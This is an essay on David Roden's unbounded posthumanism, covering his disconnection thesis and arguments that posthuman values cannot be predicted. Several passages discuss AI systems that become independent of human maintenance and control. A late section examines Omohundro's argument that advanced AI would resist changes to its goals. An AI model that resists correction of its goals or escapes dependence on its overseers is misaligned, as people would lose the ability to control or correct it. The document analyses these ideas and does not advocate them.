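# David Roden's Unbounded Posthumanism and Whether Posthuman Values Can Be Predicted

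## What Roden means by a posthuman

David Roden is a British philosopher who, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*, taught at the Open University from 2002 to 2022. He writes about what might succeed human beings if technology changes them or their machines enough. His essay *The Disconnection Thesis* (2012) defines a posthuman, and his book *Posthuman Life* (2014) develops that definition. The book's fourth chapter, "Weird Tales: Anthropologically Unbounded Posthumanism", names his view that human nature sets no limits we can know in advance on what posthumans could be like. In later papers, including *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018), he took this view far enough to raise problems for his own definition.

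### From the singularity to speculative posthumanism

Roden starts from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), in which the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence by building computers, linking networks, joining brains to machines or altering human biology. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Such an intelligence could design a better one, which could design a better one again, on ever shorter time scales. He thought existing models of the world would then fail, and he called this point the Singularity. He could describe what came afterwards only by analogy with the rise of humankind. He also doubted that ordinary notions of good and evil would still fit. He thought they assume separate, stable minds that exchange information slowly, whereas the minds he imagined could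 copy and merge parts of themselves.

Roden keeps the idea that humanity's successors might be alien but drops most of Vinge's forecast. Vinge's scenario depends on what the philosopher David Chalmers calls an extendible technology, one whose improvement brings a matching rise in the intelligence it produces. Chalmers notes that sex is not extendible, because improving it does not produce more intelligent children. Speculative posthumanism is the claim that descendants of present humans could cease to be human through technical change. It does not require an extendible technology or an intelligence explosion, so even if Vinge's scenario proved impossible, the change might still happen in another way.

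Roden cites evolution to support the claim that posthumans are possible. Natural selection has already produced new forms of life, including humans, and there is no particular reason to think this would stop now. New kinds of creature are therefore hard to rule out. This argument does not give a date or probability, or show that any particular technology would produce such a creature, but the claim does not require that.

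Speculative posthumanism makes no recommendations, so a person could accept it and hope that posthumans never appear. People often confuse it with transhumanism, an ethical programme whose supporters want to use technology to extend capacities that people already value. In a short guide to Roden's terms for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), John Danaher follows David Pearce in summarising the transhumanists' aims as super-longevity, super-intelligence and super well-being. Roden regards transhumanism as humanism with better tools. In the book's opening chapter, which appeared in Hungarian as *Humanizmus, transzhumanizmus és poszthumanizmus* (2018), he observes that earlier humanists relied on education and politics to cultivate reason and sympathy, and that transhumanists would add drugs, genetic engineering and brain-computer interfaces.

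Critical posthumanism is a movement in the humanities that criticizes the concept of the human, above all Descartes's picture of a unified, rational self separate from its body and tools. Katherine Hayles and Donna Haraway are two of its best-known writers. The philosopher Andy Clark shares their view that humans have always built technology into their thinking. He concluded that we should not believe in a posthuman future, because wired humans would only be continuing this long practice. In *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* (2010), Roden accepts Clark's premise but rejects his conclusion. If tools and symbols helped make human minds what they are, he argues, other tools might make minds of a different kind.

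### The Wide Human, wide descent and disconnection

Roden bases his central concept on the same history that Clark appeals to. Once people kept dairy herds, genes that let adults digest milk spread among them. People do arithmetic with large numbers by using numerals and learned routines such as long division. Cities and financial markets, in turn, stop working without humans to operate and maintain them. Roden calls this interlocking system of biological humans, technologies, institutions and domesticated animals the Wide Human. A thing belongs to it for as long as it depends on the system to function and contributes to the system's operation. Members of *Homo sapiens* are also "narrowly" human, whereas a mobile phone is only widely human.

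A posthuman need not be anyone's child. It might be an artificial intelligence, a synthetic organism or a mind that someone has copied onto a computer. Roden therefore replaces biological descent with wide descent, and he defines it recursively, by a starting case and a rule for going on:

- Anything that results from a technically mediated process is a wide descendant if a part of the Wide Human caused that process. The part may be biological, technological or a mixture.
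- Anything that results from a technically mediated process is also a wide descendant if another wide descendant caused that process.

If engineers build an AI system, that system designs a successor, and the successor designs a third machine that no human has ever seen, all three are wide descendants. The first counts because humans built it, and each of the others counts because a wide descendant designed it. Wide descent alone does not make something posthuman, since a toothbrush and a child conceived by IVF are also wide descendants.

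Under the disconnection thesis in Roden's 2012 essay, a wide descendant is posthuman if and only if it has left the Wide Human through technical alteration or is a wide descendant of a being that did. The second condition covers beings that never belonged to the Wide Human, such as machines built by an independent machine. The 2014 wording, which Rick Searle quotes in *The King of Weird Futures*, a review on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, also requires these descendants to be outside the Wide Human. Without that requirement, a tool that posthumans made and people came to rely on would count as a posthuman.

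Roden gives a toothbrush and a pet pig as examples of things that are widely human. If the pig escapes into a forest and thrives, it lives outside the Wide Human, but it is not posthuman, because no technical alteration gave it the power to live there.

A derelict ship is a harder case. It has dropped out of the system because it no longer serves anyone, and a salvage crew that stripped its engines would also have altered it technically, yet nobody would call it a posthuman. Roden therefore stipulates that only agents can disconnect. Otherwise hulks, ruins and discarded phones would qualify as posthuman as soon as people stopped using them. The definition thus depends heavily on what counts as an agent, and bounded and unbounded posthumanism disagree about how much an agent must have in common with human beings.

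An AI system that people must build, power and maintain has not disconnected, and Roden wrote in 2012 that this was true of the AI of the time. The test is whether a system depends on people, not how capable it is. A system that outperformed every mathematician would still belong to the Wide Human as long as it needed people to run its power stations and replace its chips. A system that controlled its own energy supply, repaired its hardware, built copies of itself and pursued purposes that no human set would be posthuman, even if it were no cleverer than its makers.

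Roden sometimes describes a posthuman as an agent that *can* act outside the Wide Human, and sometimes as one that *does*. A self-sufficient AI that went on working for people would be posthuman only on the first description. Most of his statements concern the capacity. He also allows that disconnection could be partial, or could happen slowly over many lifetimes, so there may be no single moment at which a being becomes posthuman.

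### Why independence and not a human essence

A more usual definition of a posthuman would be a being that has lost whatever makes humans human. Philosophers call such a feature an essence, meaning a property that nothing can lack and still belong to the kind. If rationality is essential to humans, then a person whom some technology deprived of reason would immediately be posthuman. Roden sees the attraction of this definition, since people with a list of essential properties could judge posthuman futures beforehand by asking how bad each loss would be. He compares this approach to negative theology, which describes God only by what God is not.

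Roden does without an essential human nature partly because, as he wrote in 2018, if there is one, nobody knows what it is. He also argues from biology, which explains how species arise through variation, selection and barriers to breeding, without appealing to essences. Many philosophers of biology therefore treat a species as a single scattered individual with a history, rather than a type with fixed conditions of membership. Roden thinks of the Wide Human in the same way. To leave it is to stop being a part of it, much as a population splits off from its parent species when the two no longer interbreed.

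The bioethicist Nicolas Agar had proposed using the biology more literally, defining posthumans as people whose enhancements created a reproductive barrier between them and everyone else. Roden objects that this test cannot be applied to machines or anything else that does not reproduce sexually. Genetic engineering also moves genes across the boundaries the test relies on.

None of this refutes the idea of a human essence. Roden says only that essentialism is misleading if the scientific picture holds generally, and someone might accept that picture for beetles and still think that being human has necessary conditions. But his definition of a posthuman does not depend on refuting essentialism, because someone who believes in a human essence can still ask whether a given being has left the Wide Human. The definition also answers critics who say that posthumans are impossible unless all humans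 share an essence that posthumans would lack. Kasper Raus, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, found Roden convincing on this point because these critics assume that only a difference of essence could be significant.

Searle is less satisfied with the definition because he sees no reason why beings that leave the Wide Human should be stranger than beings that emerge inside it, where the money, the people and the technical leverage are. He is probably right, but the definition implies nothing about what a posthuman is like. A disconnected robot might share most human tastes, while an AI system that depended on its owners for everything might have values that no human recognised and still not be posthuman in Roden's sense. The objection therefore does not refute the definition but limits its use, because a person who worries about alien values cannot just watch for independence.

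### Why "alteration" and not "enhancement"

Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist philosopher, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity, such as health span or cognition, that greatly exceeds anything a current human could reach without new technology. Roden avoids the language of enhancement and writes "alteration" instead. To enhance a capacity is to make it work better, so the word assumes that humans and their successors can be placed on the same scale. There may be no such scale, because posthumans might lack some human capacities and have others for which humans have no concept.

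Roden uses the Borg, from the television series *Star Trek*, as an example. They form a collective whose great cognitive and technical power comes from a dense network of "drones", each of whom has lost the ability to reflect and act as an individual. The Borg thus suppress the capacities whose growth Bostrom has in mind, yet they seem a conceivable form of posthuman life.

A less familiar example concerns thought itself. Philosophers call a mental state a propositional attitude when a sentence can express its content, such as the belief that it is raining or the wish to go home. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by such states. When a woman picks up an umbrella, her neighbour explains this by her belief that it is raining and her desire to stay dry. Ordinary talk about values also relies on these states, since describing what someone values largely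 means describing what she wants and what she believes is worth doing.

Roden thinks that technology could end this form of thought. He begins with Donald Davidson, who held that having beliefs requires understanding that a belief may be mistaken, and that this understanding requires a public language in which people compare their beliefs. If Davidson is right, beliefs would not outlast language. Roden finds a possible replacement for language in the work of the computer scientist Brian MacLennan. Whereas words fall into distinct types that a reader can tell apart, MacLennan described images that vary continuously, with every tiny variation carrying meaning. He argued that these images could still combine with one another and represent operations on other images, as sentences combine and describe other sentences. People who shared such images in a virtual reality might stop needing language.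 They would then lose the capacity for propositional attitudes along with it, but would have gained another central capacity.

Roden concedes that the theories behind this scenario may be wrong. Davidson's condition is contentious even apart from the technology, since it implies that infants and other animals have no beliefs. But the scenario only has to be conceivable to matter for the choice between "alteration" and "enhancement".

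Because "alteration" is a neutral word, it also covers a technical process that left people far less capable than before, and it would be odd to call those people posthuman. Roden answers that beings with greatly reduced powers would be unlikely to meet the independence requirement by managing outside the Wide Human, though he does not rule it out entirely.

### Three claims about what humans can know

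In *Letters from the Ocean Terminus* (2016), a piece that mixes theory with fiction, Roden remarks that the disconnection thesis "codifies current levels of ignorance". The ignorance could be of several kinds, and three claims are easy to run together:

- **A.** Nobody can know in advance of any limits on posthuman agency.
- **B.** Nobody can predict posthuman values before disconnection.
- **C.** Humans could not understand posthumans even afterwards.

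B could be true even if A is false. Suppose we knew that every possible agent must respond to reasons. A would then be false, because it denies that anyone can know such a limit. But humans respond to reasons and still differ widely in their values, so a forecaster who knew only that a new agent responds to reasons could say little about what it would want. C also does not follow from B. Parents cannot predict what a newborn will care about at forty, but they may understand the adult well.

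Roden holds A and B generally. The publisher's description of *Posthuman Life* states B as the claim that people who are not posthuman cannot anticipate how posthumans will assess the world. His position on C changed. In 2010 he introduced speculative posthumanism as the view that posthumans might be unintelligible in human terms. In a 2011 abstract, *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, he still used "disconnection thesis" for the possibility that posthuman lives might be closed to human thought or evaluation. By 2012 he used the phrase for the definition by independence and was arguing against the strongest form of C.

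The argument is that if humans could never understand posthumans, even in principle, this inability would be part of a fixed human essence. There are no such essences, so there is no ground for calling posthumans uninterpretable in principle. Technology that can create posthumans might also create interfaces to them, or thinkers capable of both propositional and non-propositional thought. Humans who had not changed themselves to match might still fail to understand posthumans in practice. The argument depends on its first premise, which one could doubt because a limit on human understanding might come from something as plain as the size of human memory rather than from an essence.

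In a passage that the blog Synthetic Zero reproduced as *dark posthumanism the weird template* (2016), Roden repeats that an agent's independence from humans does not make it unintelligible, but he now sees reasons to think that some posthumans could be "effectively uninterpretable". By 2018 his example is the hyperplastic agent, an imagined being that can alter any part of itself as finely as it likes. He argues that humans could not interpret such a being if mental states depend on physical states but nobody can infer one from the other. He adds that significant hyperplasticity may not be possible in a world like ours.

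## Does agency have to resemble human agency?

On Roden's definition only agents can disconnect, so the range of possible posthumans depends on what an agent has to be like. Roden, in *On Reason and Spectral Machines* (2017), distinguishes two views. Bounded posthumanism is the view that any posthuman agent must share some basic structure of human agency. He sets it out as an argument:

1. Every agent satisfies certain constraints on thought and action.
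2. If an agent knows that it is one, it can correctly infer that every other agent satisfies them too.
3. Human beings know that they are agents.
4. Human beings can therefore correctly infer that all agents satisfy the constraints.
5. Posthumans, if there were any, would be agents.
6. Human beings can therefore correctly infer that posthumans would satisfy the constraints.

Kant called such constraints transcendental, meaning that without them there could be no experience or action at all. Philosophers in his tradition expect to find them by reflection, without having to observe the agents themselves. Unbounded posthumanism is the view that nobody can know of such constraints on posthuman agents in advance. It leaves open whether all agents have something in common. Suppose that every possible agent uses language, but that nobody could work this out beforehand. The first premise would then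 be true and the second false, and unbounded posthumanism would be correct. Roden's two main arguments concern what people can know, so they bear mostly on the second premise.

Roden's example of the bounded view is Daryl Wennemann's book *Posthuman Personhood* (2013). Wennemann takes from Kant the idea that agents can justify their actions by reasons and shared norms. He holds that a person can reflect on itself and its world as a member of a community. On this view, posthumans might be robots with strange bodies and habits, but they would be social beings and would probably use language.

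If Wennemann is right, posthumans would share a basic moral structure with us. They would understand a request for justification, hold one another to norms and recognise that they could owe someone an answer, though people might still detest their aims. On the unbounded view, even this shared structure is uncertain. Posthumans might argue with us about justice, or they might have no practice of justifying anything. The view leaves both possibilities open because nobody can rule out the second by thinking about what agency is.

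### Dark phenomenology

One way to look for constraints on every mind is phenomenology, the study of experience from the point of view of the person who has it. Edmund Husserl and Maurice Merleau-Ponty thought that careful reflection could reveal what any experience of a world must be like. The experience of time was a central example. To hear a melody, a listener has to hold on to the notes that have just sounded and anticipate the next ones. Without some such link between past, present and expected experience, she could not experience melodies or lasting objects.

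Roden replies that much of experience is "dark", meaning that having it gives a person little or no understanding of it. Someone who compares two nearly identical shades of red side by side can see that they differ. If she sees one of them alone a minute later, she usually cannot tell which it is. The difference was part of her experience and may have affected what she did, but she could not remember or describe it.

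Roden thinks that the experience of time is dark in the same way. It seems to flow continuously, but people could know that it does only by examining it in much finer detail than attention and memory allow. A film also looks continuous, although it consists of separate frames. If the fine structure of lived time is what gives people access to a world, they have that structure without knowing what it is, so they have no grounds for saying that every mind must have it too.

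Roden's thesis implies that people have less first-hand knowledge of their own experience than they suppose. He does not mean that experience is an illusion. In a 2020 interview with Bogna Konior in the journal Oraxiom, he said that the thesis is compatible with theories that deny that experience has special inner properties, but does not entail them. The thesis also leaves open how much science can find out about experience by other means.

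The argument works well against claims that depend on the fine structure of experience. It works less well against coarser claims, because a person who cannot tell whether her experience is continuous can still tell that the thunder came after the lightning. It also does not apply to arguments that start from what action requires, since these do not depend on introspection. For instance, an agent that could not register the order of events could not adjust its behaviour to what had just happened. Registering that order may well be a requirement for every agent, but we could infer almost nothing from it about what an agent values.

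### The unexplained interpreter

Other philosophers look for the constraints in social life, and Roden's main opponents among them are Donald Davidson and Robert Brandom. Davidson argues that beliefs require language, as discussed earlier in connection with "alteration". His example is a dog that seems to know its master is home. If the master is also the president of the bank, does the dog know that the president of the bank is home? Davidson thought we have no real idea how to settle this, because only speech lets us distinguish thoughts so finely.

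Brandom, an American philosopher, gives a more detailed theory in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He begins by criticizing Daniel Dennett's view that a thing has beliefs if attributing beliefs and desires to it is a good way to predict what it does. By this test, a frog that catches flies has beliefs. Brandom objects that the frog's beliefs then depend on the observer who attributes them, and that Dennett has not explained what makes someone an observer.

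His own explanation is that thought belongs to communities whose members hold each other responsible for what they say. According to Brandom (2018), making a claim means committing oneself, and understanding a claim means knowing what the speaker is committed to, what would entitle her to it and what would be incompatible with it. Suppose a woman sees a masked figure in a red costume climbing a skyscraper and says that Spiderman is climbing it. She is not entitled to add that Peter Parker is climbing it unless she learns that they are the same man. Her listeners keep track of these commitments and entitlements. If thinking requires this, any posthuman with thoughts of its own would belong to a community of speakers who assess one another.

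Roden asks what makes it true that a community follows one rule rather than another. Brandom himself rejects the answer that rules are just regular patterns of behaviour, and he relies on an example from Saul Kripke. Imagine a person who has only ever added numbers below 57. Her answers fit addition, but they also fit a rule that Kripke calls "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise x quus y = 5.

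A person's past behaviour doesn't settle which rule she has been following. Brandom thinks the answers she is disposed to give don't settle it either, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and a rule has to separate mistakes from correct answers.

Brandom's alternative is that norms exist because creatures treat each other's actions as correct or incorrect. To avoid assuming thought, he imagines creatures that merely respond differently to different acts. A ticket-taker opens the door to someone with a ticket and thereby makes the ticket an entitlement to enter. Roden, following Dennett and Anandi Hattiangadi, objects that Kripke's problem remains, because the ticket-taker's behaviour fits more than one rule. The rule could be that ticket-holders may enter, that only ticket-holders born within five miles may enter, or that nobody may enter and the ticket-taker has made a mistake.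 If Brandom adds that the ticket-taker *thinks* ticket-holders are entitled to enter, he assumes the kind of thought he set out to explain. Joseph Heath tried to repair the account by having two creatures learn to expect sanctions from each other, but an expectation is already a thought about something.

One might say instead that behaviour follows a norm if a competent interpreter would judge that it does. Roden asks who counts as a competent interpreter. If competence means belonging to a community with norms, the explanation is circular. If it means something else, neither Davidson nor Brandom has explained what, so they cannot say which kinds of being could be interpreters or agents. In the Oraxiom interview, Roden joked that Davidson more or less assumes a man in a pith helmet with a notebook. Roden does not conclude that such theories are false, but he thinks the fact that people interpret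 each other cannot show what every possible mind is like.

### Brandom's defence and the rationalists

Roden himself mentions one of several ways to resist this argument. John Heil and C. B. Martin treat a disposition as a real power that something may block, not just a summary of what a person would do. A tired accountant who gets a sum wrong might still have the power to add, even though fatigue has blocked it. If that is right, facts about dispositions could distinguish mistakes from correct answers, and norms could have a natural basis.

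The blog post *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020), a reply to Roden, suggests that Brandom's later work on Hegel tries to address the problem. Brandom compares people who use concepts to common-law judges, who decide a new case by presenting earlier decisions as steps towards the rule they now apply. What a rule requires becomes determinate over time, as later judges take up earlier decisions. This explains how an existing practice can correct itself, but it is less clear that it answers Roden, because one can still ask what qualifies someone as a judge.

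Brandom could also say that Roden has found a gap in an explanation, not a counterexample. Biologists knew that animals inherit traits long before they could explain how, and someone might likewise know that thought requires norms without being able to say how norms began. Roden needs only the weaker conclusion that nobody has yet justified the constraint, but a better theory of norms could overturn that conclusion.

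The rationalists whom Roden criticises, chiefly Reza Negarestani and Ray Brassier, build on this tradition without tying reason to the human animal. In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II* (2014), Negarestani places the meaning of "human" in the "space of reasons", the network of claims that people can justify or challenge. On his view, people who accept a commitment also take on its consequences, some of which may force them to revise their idea of what a human being is. In *The Inhuman (shortened version)*, posted in 2022, he rejects the idea of a fixed human essence as firmly as Roden does, although he adds that he now has objections to the piece.

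Wolfendale (2018) gives a fuller argument in *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens*. He says that animals have evolved to solve particular problems within a fixed frame. Humans' practical sense of weight, for example, works because they evolved in the Earth's gravity. But precise rules connect the concept of mass to force and acceleration, so people can use it to reason about places where their sense of weight would mislead them. Language makes this possible because there is no limit in principle to what might follow from a sentence. Wolfendale therefore thinks that reason could operate in entirely alien bodies, much as the same protocol can run on different machines. He mentions Roden only in two notes, in one of which he offers his own picture of language and technology as another way to conceive of the Wide Human.

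These philosophers hold that a thinker must be able to get things wrong by its own standards and correct itself. In *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist*, a review of Negarestani's book *Intelligence and Spirit*, Moynihan (2019) contrasts intelligence as the power to be correct with intelligence as mere power. A system that could never question the assumptions behind its own actions would lack something important to us, and might fail badly when its circumstances changed.

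But Wolfendale shows at most that language gave humans this ability. The continuous images that MacLennan described might be another source of it. A powerful agent also need not be able to question everything. In 2020 Roden cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered the game of Go by playing against successive versions of itself, as a challenge to accepted ideas of intelligence. A rationalist can reply that such a program is not an agent, because it gives no reasons for its moves. This dispute is partly about the word "agent", since a machine that maintained itself and pursued ends without giving reasons would affect people just as much whatever philosophers called it.

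### Functional autonomy

Roden's own definition of a posthuman still needs some idea of agency. In *Posthuman Life* he uses functional autonomy, a self-maintaining system's power to use its surroundings to keep going and to become useful to other things. Functional autonomy comes in degrees. Arthritis reduces it by restricting how a person can move, and learning a skill increases it. A system can have functional autonomy without language, beliefs or membership of a community. A bacterium that swims towards sugar would have a little, and a derelict ship, which does nothing to maintain itself, would have none.

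Kasper Raus's review of the book asked for more on the difference between an agent and a moral agent. A system can maintain itself without being able to act rightly or wrongly. Raus also thought that Roden's discussion of moral autonomy concentrates on reflection about principles and neglects moral motivation and emotion. Given the distinction between agents and moral agents, Wennemann could concede that a self-repairing machine is an agent and still maintain that a *moral* agent must respond to reasons. People who hoped to share a moral community with posthumans would then know one condition for it, but they could not know whether posthumans would meet it.

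### Agents that nobody could recognise

By 2018 Roden thought that even functional autonomy assumed too much. He called the position based on it UP1, the first version of unbounded posthumanism, and asked what "self-maintaining" means in general. An animal maintains itself by keeping its temperature and the boundary of its body within certain limits, but he saw no reason why posthumans should have such fixed limits. A hyperplastic agent, which could alter any part of itself, might preserve only its ability to keep changing. The second version, UP2, therefore drops self-maintenance and leaves the concept of an agent with no fixed content.

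Roden accepts that this is a problem for his own definition. Without an account of what an agent is, nobody can say when one has disconnected, and the boundary between the Wide Human and the posthuman becomes unclear. In a post on Synthetic Zero in the same year, Roden wrote that we have no model of thought, meaning or subjectivity left with which to set limits. What "disconnection" refers to would become clear only as disconnections took place.

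Roden presents the difficulty as a dialogue between the sea monsters Scylla and Charybdis. Scylla says that there could be agents that no one could recognise, so the concept of agency extends further than our ability to apply it. Charybdis finds this absurd, because a concept cannot cover things it does not apply to, and concludes that such beings would not be agents. He thinks Charybdis's answer does not help either, since it reduces agents to whatever we happen to call agents.

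Charybdis asks too much if she means that we must be able to detect every agent. Planets orbited other stars before anyone could observe them, and they counted as planets because they resembled known planets in the relevant ways. UP1 allows for undetected agents in the same way. A system might maintain itself so slowly, or on so large a scale, that no human ever noticed, and it would still be an agent because it maintained itself. On UP2 there is no such resemblance, so calling an unrecognisable thing an agent does not distinguish it from a thunderstorm, and the derelict ship that Roden excluded becomes a candidate again. Roden also grants that significant hyperplasticity may be impossible, so it seems a weak reason for giving up UP1.

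*Note on Anthropocentrism* (2020), a post on the same blog as the reply about Brandom, proposes a middle course. It draws on Richard Rorty's distinction between giving one's own point of view a special place in the universe and starting from it because one has to start somewhere. People begin with the concept of agency they apply to each other, but no one can say in advance how far they might revise it. Future posthumans might have a concept that made sense of their own agency and of ours, including our failure to understand theirs. On this view, an agent that nobody can recognise today might be recognisable later. Roden could accept most of this, because the post sets no prior limit on how the concept may change. But its account requires some history that connects the later concept to ours, and UP2 provides none.

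### Constraints that remain

Roden's full name for his position is anthropologically unbounded posthumanism, and the limits on posthuman agents that he rejects are those derived from human agency. We can still know of physical limits. A posthuman would need energy and would give off heat, and no signal between its parts could travel faster than light. Roden leaves it to observation and engineering to settle what posthuman agents are like.

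Evolution would also constrain posthumans if they copied themselves with variations and competed for materials, because lineages that failed to replace their losses would die out. The first posthumans would have to develop from machines or organisms that people or their technologies could make. A design that broke down without human repair could not survive outside the Wide Human. These constraints depend on circumstances and technology, and engineers can revise their estimates of them as they learn more. Wennemann, by contrast, meant his constraint to hold for every agent, whatever its design.

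## Two arguments that posthuman values cannot be predicted

We learn very little about what a posthuman would care about from knowing that it would need energy and repairs. Roden argues against two other ways of predicting its values: studying the technology that would produce it, and working out which goals a self-improving machine would keep. His 2012 argument against the first is that nobody can work out what a disconnection will be like before it happens. His 2015 argument against the second is that an agent with complete control over its own structure could not foresee its future beliefs and desires, and that people could not understand it in those terms either.

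### Disconnection as an emergent event

Mind uploading, synthetic biology and AI might each lead to disconnection, and they may have little else in common. Roden infers that speculating about any of them gives us no substantive information about posthuman lives. There is also no earlier disconnection to learn from. He adds that only a working prototype can show for certain that a technology is feasible. By the time someone builds one for a technology that can produce posthumans, a disconnection may already be starting.

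He concludes that a disconnection would probably be diachronically emergent. A diachronically emergent property appears over time, and nobody can infer it from the starting state of the process. The only way to find it is to let the process run. The argument has four steps:

1. No disconnection has ever happened, and many unrelated technologies might cause one.
2. Nobody therefore has evidence of what one would be like.
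3. A disconnection is therefore probably diachronically emergent.
4. If it is, nobody can predict its morally important features before it happens.

Roden takes the idea of emergence from the philosophers Paul Humphreys and Mark Bedau. Humphreys (2008), in *Computational and Conceptual Emergence*, classes Bedau's version as inferential, meaning it concerns what one can derive from what. Roden's argument therefore depends on whether a lack of evidence shows that something cannot be derived, and on whether something that cannot be derived is also unpredictable.

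### Ignorance and underivability

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if we can derive it from the rules for the system's parts and the external conditions, but only by simulation. Simulating a system means applying its rules step by step.

His main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell survives only if two or three were. Some patterns are easy to predict, such as a square of four living cells, which never changes. But a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino grows and throws off debris for 1,103 steps before it settles down. As far as Bedau knew, the only way to learn this was to run the game.

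Bedau stresses that weak emergence does not depend on what people happen to know, since even a calculator of unlimited power would have to work through the simulation step by step. Roden's evidence, however, is about human knowledge. He points out that nobody in the nineteenth century could have foreseen the global impact of the formal languages that Frege and Boole were developing, which later became the basis of programming languages. This shows that forecasters lacked the relevant knowledge, but not that the impact could be derived only by simulation.

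Bedau admits that claims of weak emergence usually lack proof, and he accepts empirical support instead. For example, people who know the rules of the Game of Life perfectly still have to run it to find out how the R pentomino develops. Nobody has comparable evidence about disconnection, because nobody knows the rules of the process that would lead to it.

Roden could argue more directly that weak emergence is common in complex systems, as Bedau believes, and that the Wide Human is such a system. This would support step 3 but weaken step 4. Bedau accepts that a knife's ability to slice bread may be weakly emergent relative to its molecules, yet people can predict from their experience of other knives that it will slice bread. Posthumans are hard to predict because there is nothing similar to learn from, and calling them emergent adds little to that explanation.

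A later revision of Bedau's account makes emergence an even weaker reason for pessimism. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, argues that weak emergence also requires a system's large-scale states to be compressible, meaning that they can be described more briefly than by listing them all. On her account, an emergent process has patterns that an observer might learn.

Disconnection is also not the only kind of change without precedent. Searle objected on the blog Utopia or Dystopia that something just as strange could emerge inside the Wide Human, and his objection applies here too. Roden replied in the comments that he had some sympathy with it.

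### Prediction by simulation or trial

Bedau counts a simulation as a derivation. If people know a system's rules and all the external conditions, they can predict a weakly emergent state with certainty by running a simulation, without waiting for the real process to happen.

Nobody could do this for all of human technology. The Wide Human is an open system, so the result would depend on countless accidents, which Bedau says we could know only in principle. Also, since the Game of Life can carry out any computation, no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary pattern will ever settle down. The distant future of a program that keeps changing itself might be just as hard to determine.

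But people can often predict what usually happens without predicting each case. Bedau shows two random starting patterns in the Game of Life. One had produced no "glider", a small pattern that moves across the grid, after 115 steps. In the other, a glider was emerging by step 26. Nobody could have known in advance which would produce a glider sooner, but an observer can run many random patterns and measure how often gliders soon appear.

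Bedau's other example, a model designed by Norman Packard, is closer to living agents. In it, simulated creatures look for food, and their genes determine how they respond to their surroundings. Earlier work had suggested that populations did best when mutation rates were near a critical range, between about one in a thousand and one in a hundred. Bedau and his colleagues therefore expected mutation rates to move into this range if the rates could evolve too, and they did. When the researchers scrambled all the genes that controlled behaviour, the mutation rates rose while the population adapted again and then fell back. The researchers thus predicted the pattern from a general hypothesis, although nobody could have predicted the history of each creature.

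People could study a possible posthuman in a similar way. They could run many copies of it under different conditions, keep the copies dependent on people for power and hardware, and record what they pursued. Because of this dependence, the copies would not have disconnected. If their values stayed the same after disconnection, the trial would have revealed posthuman values in advance, which Roden thinks impossible.

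The agents' values might change after the trial. An independent agent would meet situations the trial left out, and might change itself in ways it could not in confinement. These are good reasons to distrust a reassuring result, but they do not show that we could learn nothing from trials. A realistic trial might also be dangerous, since its designers would have to build something very close to a posthuman.

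Roden concedes that a diachronically emergent event is unpredictable only the first time. Once people have observed one, they can predict later events of the same type from the same causes. He does not say which disconnections belong to the same type, so it is unclear how much this helps. People might learn little about a synthetic organism from an uploaded mind that became independent. But Roden allows that disconnection can happen by degrees, so people might learn from a partial case before a fuller one of the same kind.

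### Omohundro's argument for stable goals

If an AI system tended to protect its goals, its current values would be a good guide to its later ones, however much it improved itself. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how desirable it is. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

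Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that a system judges a possible change by its current goals. He imagines an agent that loves books and could acquire the goal of burning them. If it accepted the new goal, it would later destroy what it now values, so it has a reason to refuse. It also has a reason to study itself carefully before changing its own code, and to make explicit any goals its designers left implicit.

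Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A system might have a strange utility function that rewards it for changing that function. It might save memory by deleting parts of the function that it never expects to use. Or it might adopt a desire for revenge that puts it at a disadvantage, and reveal this desire to its rivals to deter them from harming it.

Apart from these cases, Omohundro assumed that a self-modifying agent could tell which changes would alter its goals. Roden developed his idea of the hyperplastic agent from this work, and he lists a 2013 essay on it subtitled "Smearing Omohundro's Basic AI Drives". A hyperplastic agent can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of itself without losing its agency or its power to make such changes. Humans are only plastic, because they can change themselves through study or therapy but cannot choose a belief and rewrite the part of the brain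 that underlies it.

### Anomalous monism and the hyperplastic agent

Roden argues in *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability* that a hyperplastic agent could not use the concepts of belief and desire to predict the results of changing itself. He relies on Donald Davidson's anomalous monism, the view that every mental event is a physical event but no strict laws link mental and physical descriptions.

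Davidson wanted to reconcile three claims: that mental events cause physical events and vice versa, that causes and effects fall under strict laws, and that there are no strict laws for predicting mental events. He proposed that a law covers events only under certain descriptions. In Roden's example, Helen sees blood in the kitchen and comes to believe that someone has murdered Justin. No strict law links seeing blood to beliefs about murder. But both are also physical events, and a strict law might link them under their physical descriptions.

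Davidson rejected strict psychophysical laws because of how people attribute beliefs. Suppose scientists have always found a certain brain state in people who believe it is raining, and then find it in a woman who says the sky is clear and opens her umbrella to keep off the sun. Her words and actions would give them good reason to deny that she believes it is raining, despite her brain state. Davidson thought such evidence could always lead us to revise an attribution, so no physical description could settle what a person believes.

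Roden's argument then runs as follows:

1. Every mental event is a physical event, but there are no strict psychophysical laws.
2. An agent that knows exactly how it will change physically therefore cannot deduce what it will believe or want afterwards.
3. Rough generalisations from earlier changes are reliable only if the agent's basic design stays fairly constant.
4. A hyperplastic agent can change any part of its design, so it cannot assume that earlier generalisations will still hold.
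5. To plan a change, an agent must describe the intended result in terms that it can reliably infer from the physical change.
6. A hyperplastic agent therefore could not plan its self-changes in terms of beliefs and values.
7. Humans trying to interpret the agent would face the same problem, because it could remove any belief regardless of the evidence for it.
8. Interpreting an unknown creature, as Davidson understands it, requires us to assume that its beliefs are mostly true and that it is largely rational.
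9. We therefore could not interpret a hyperplastic agent by attributing beliefs and desires to it.

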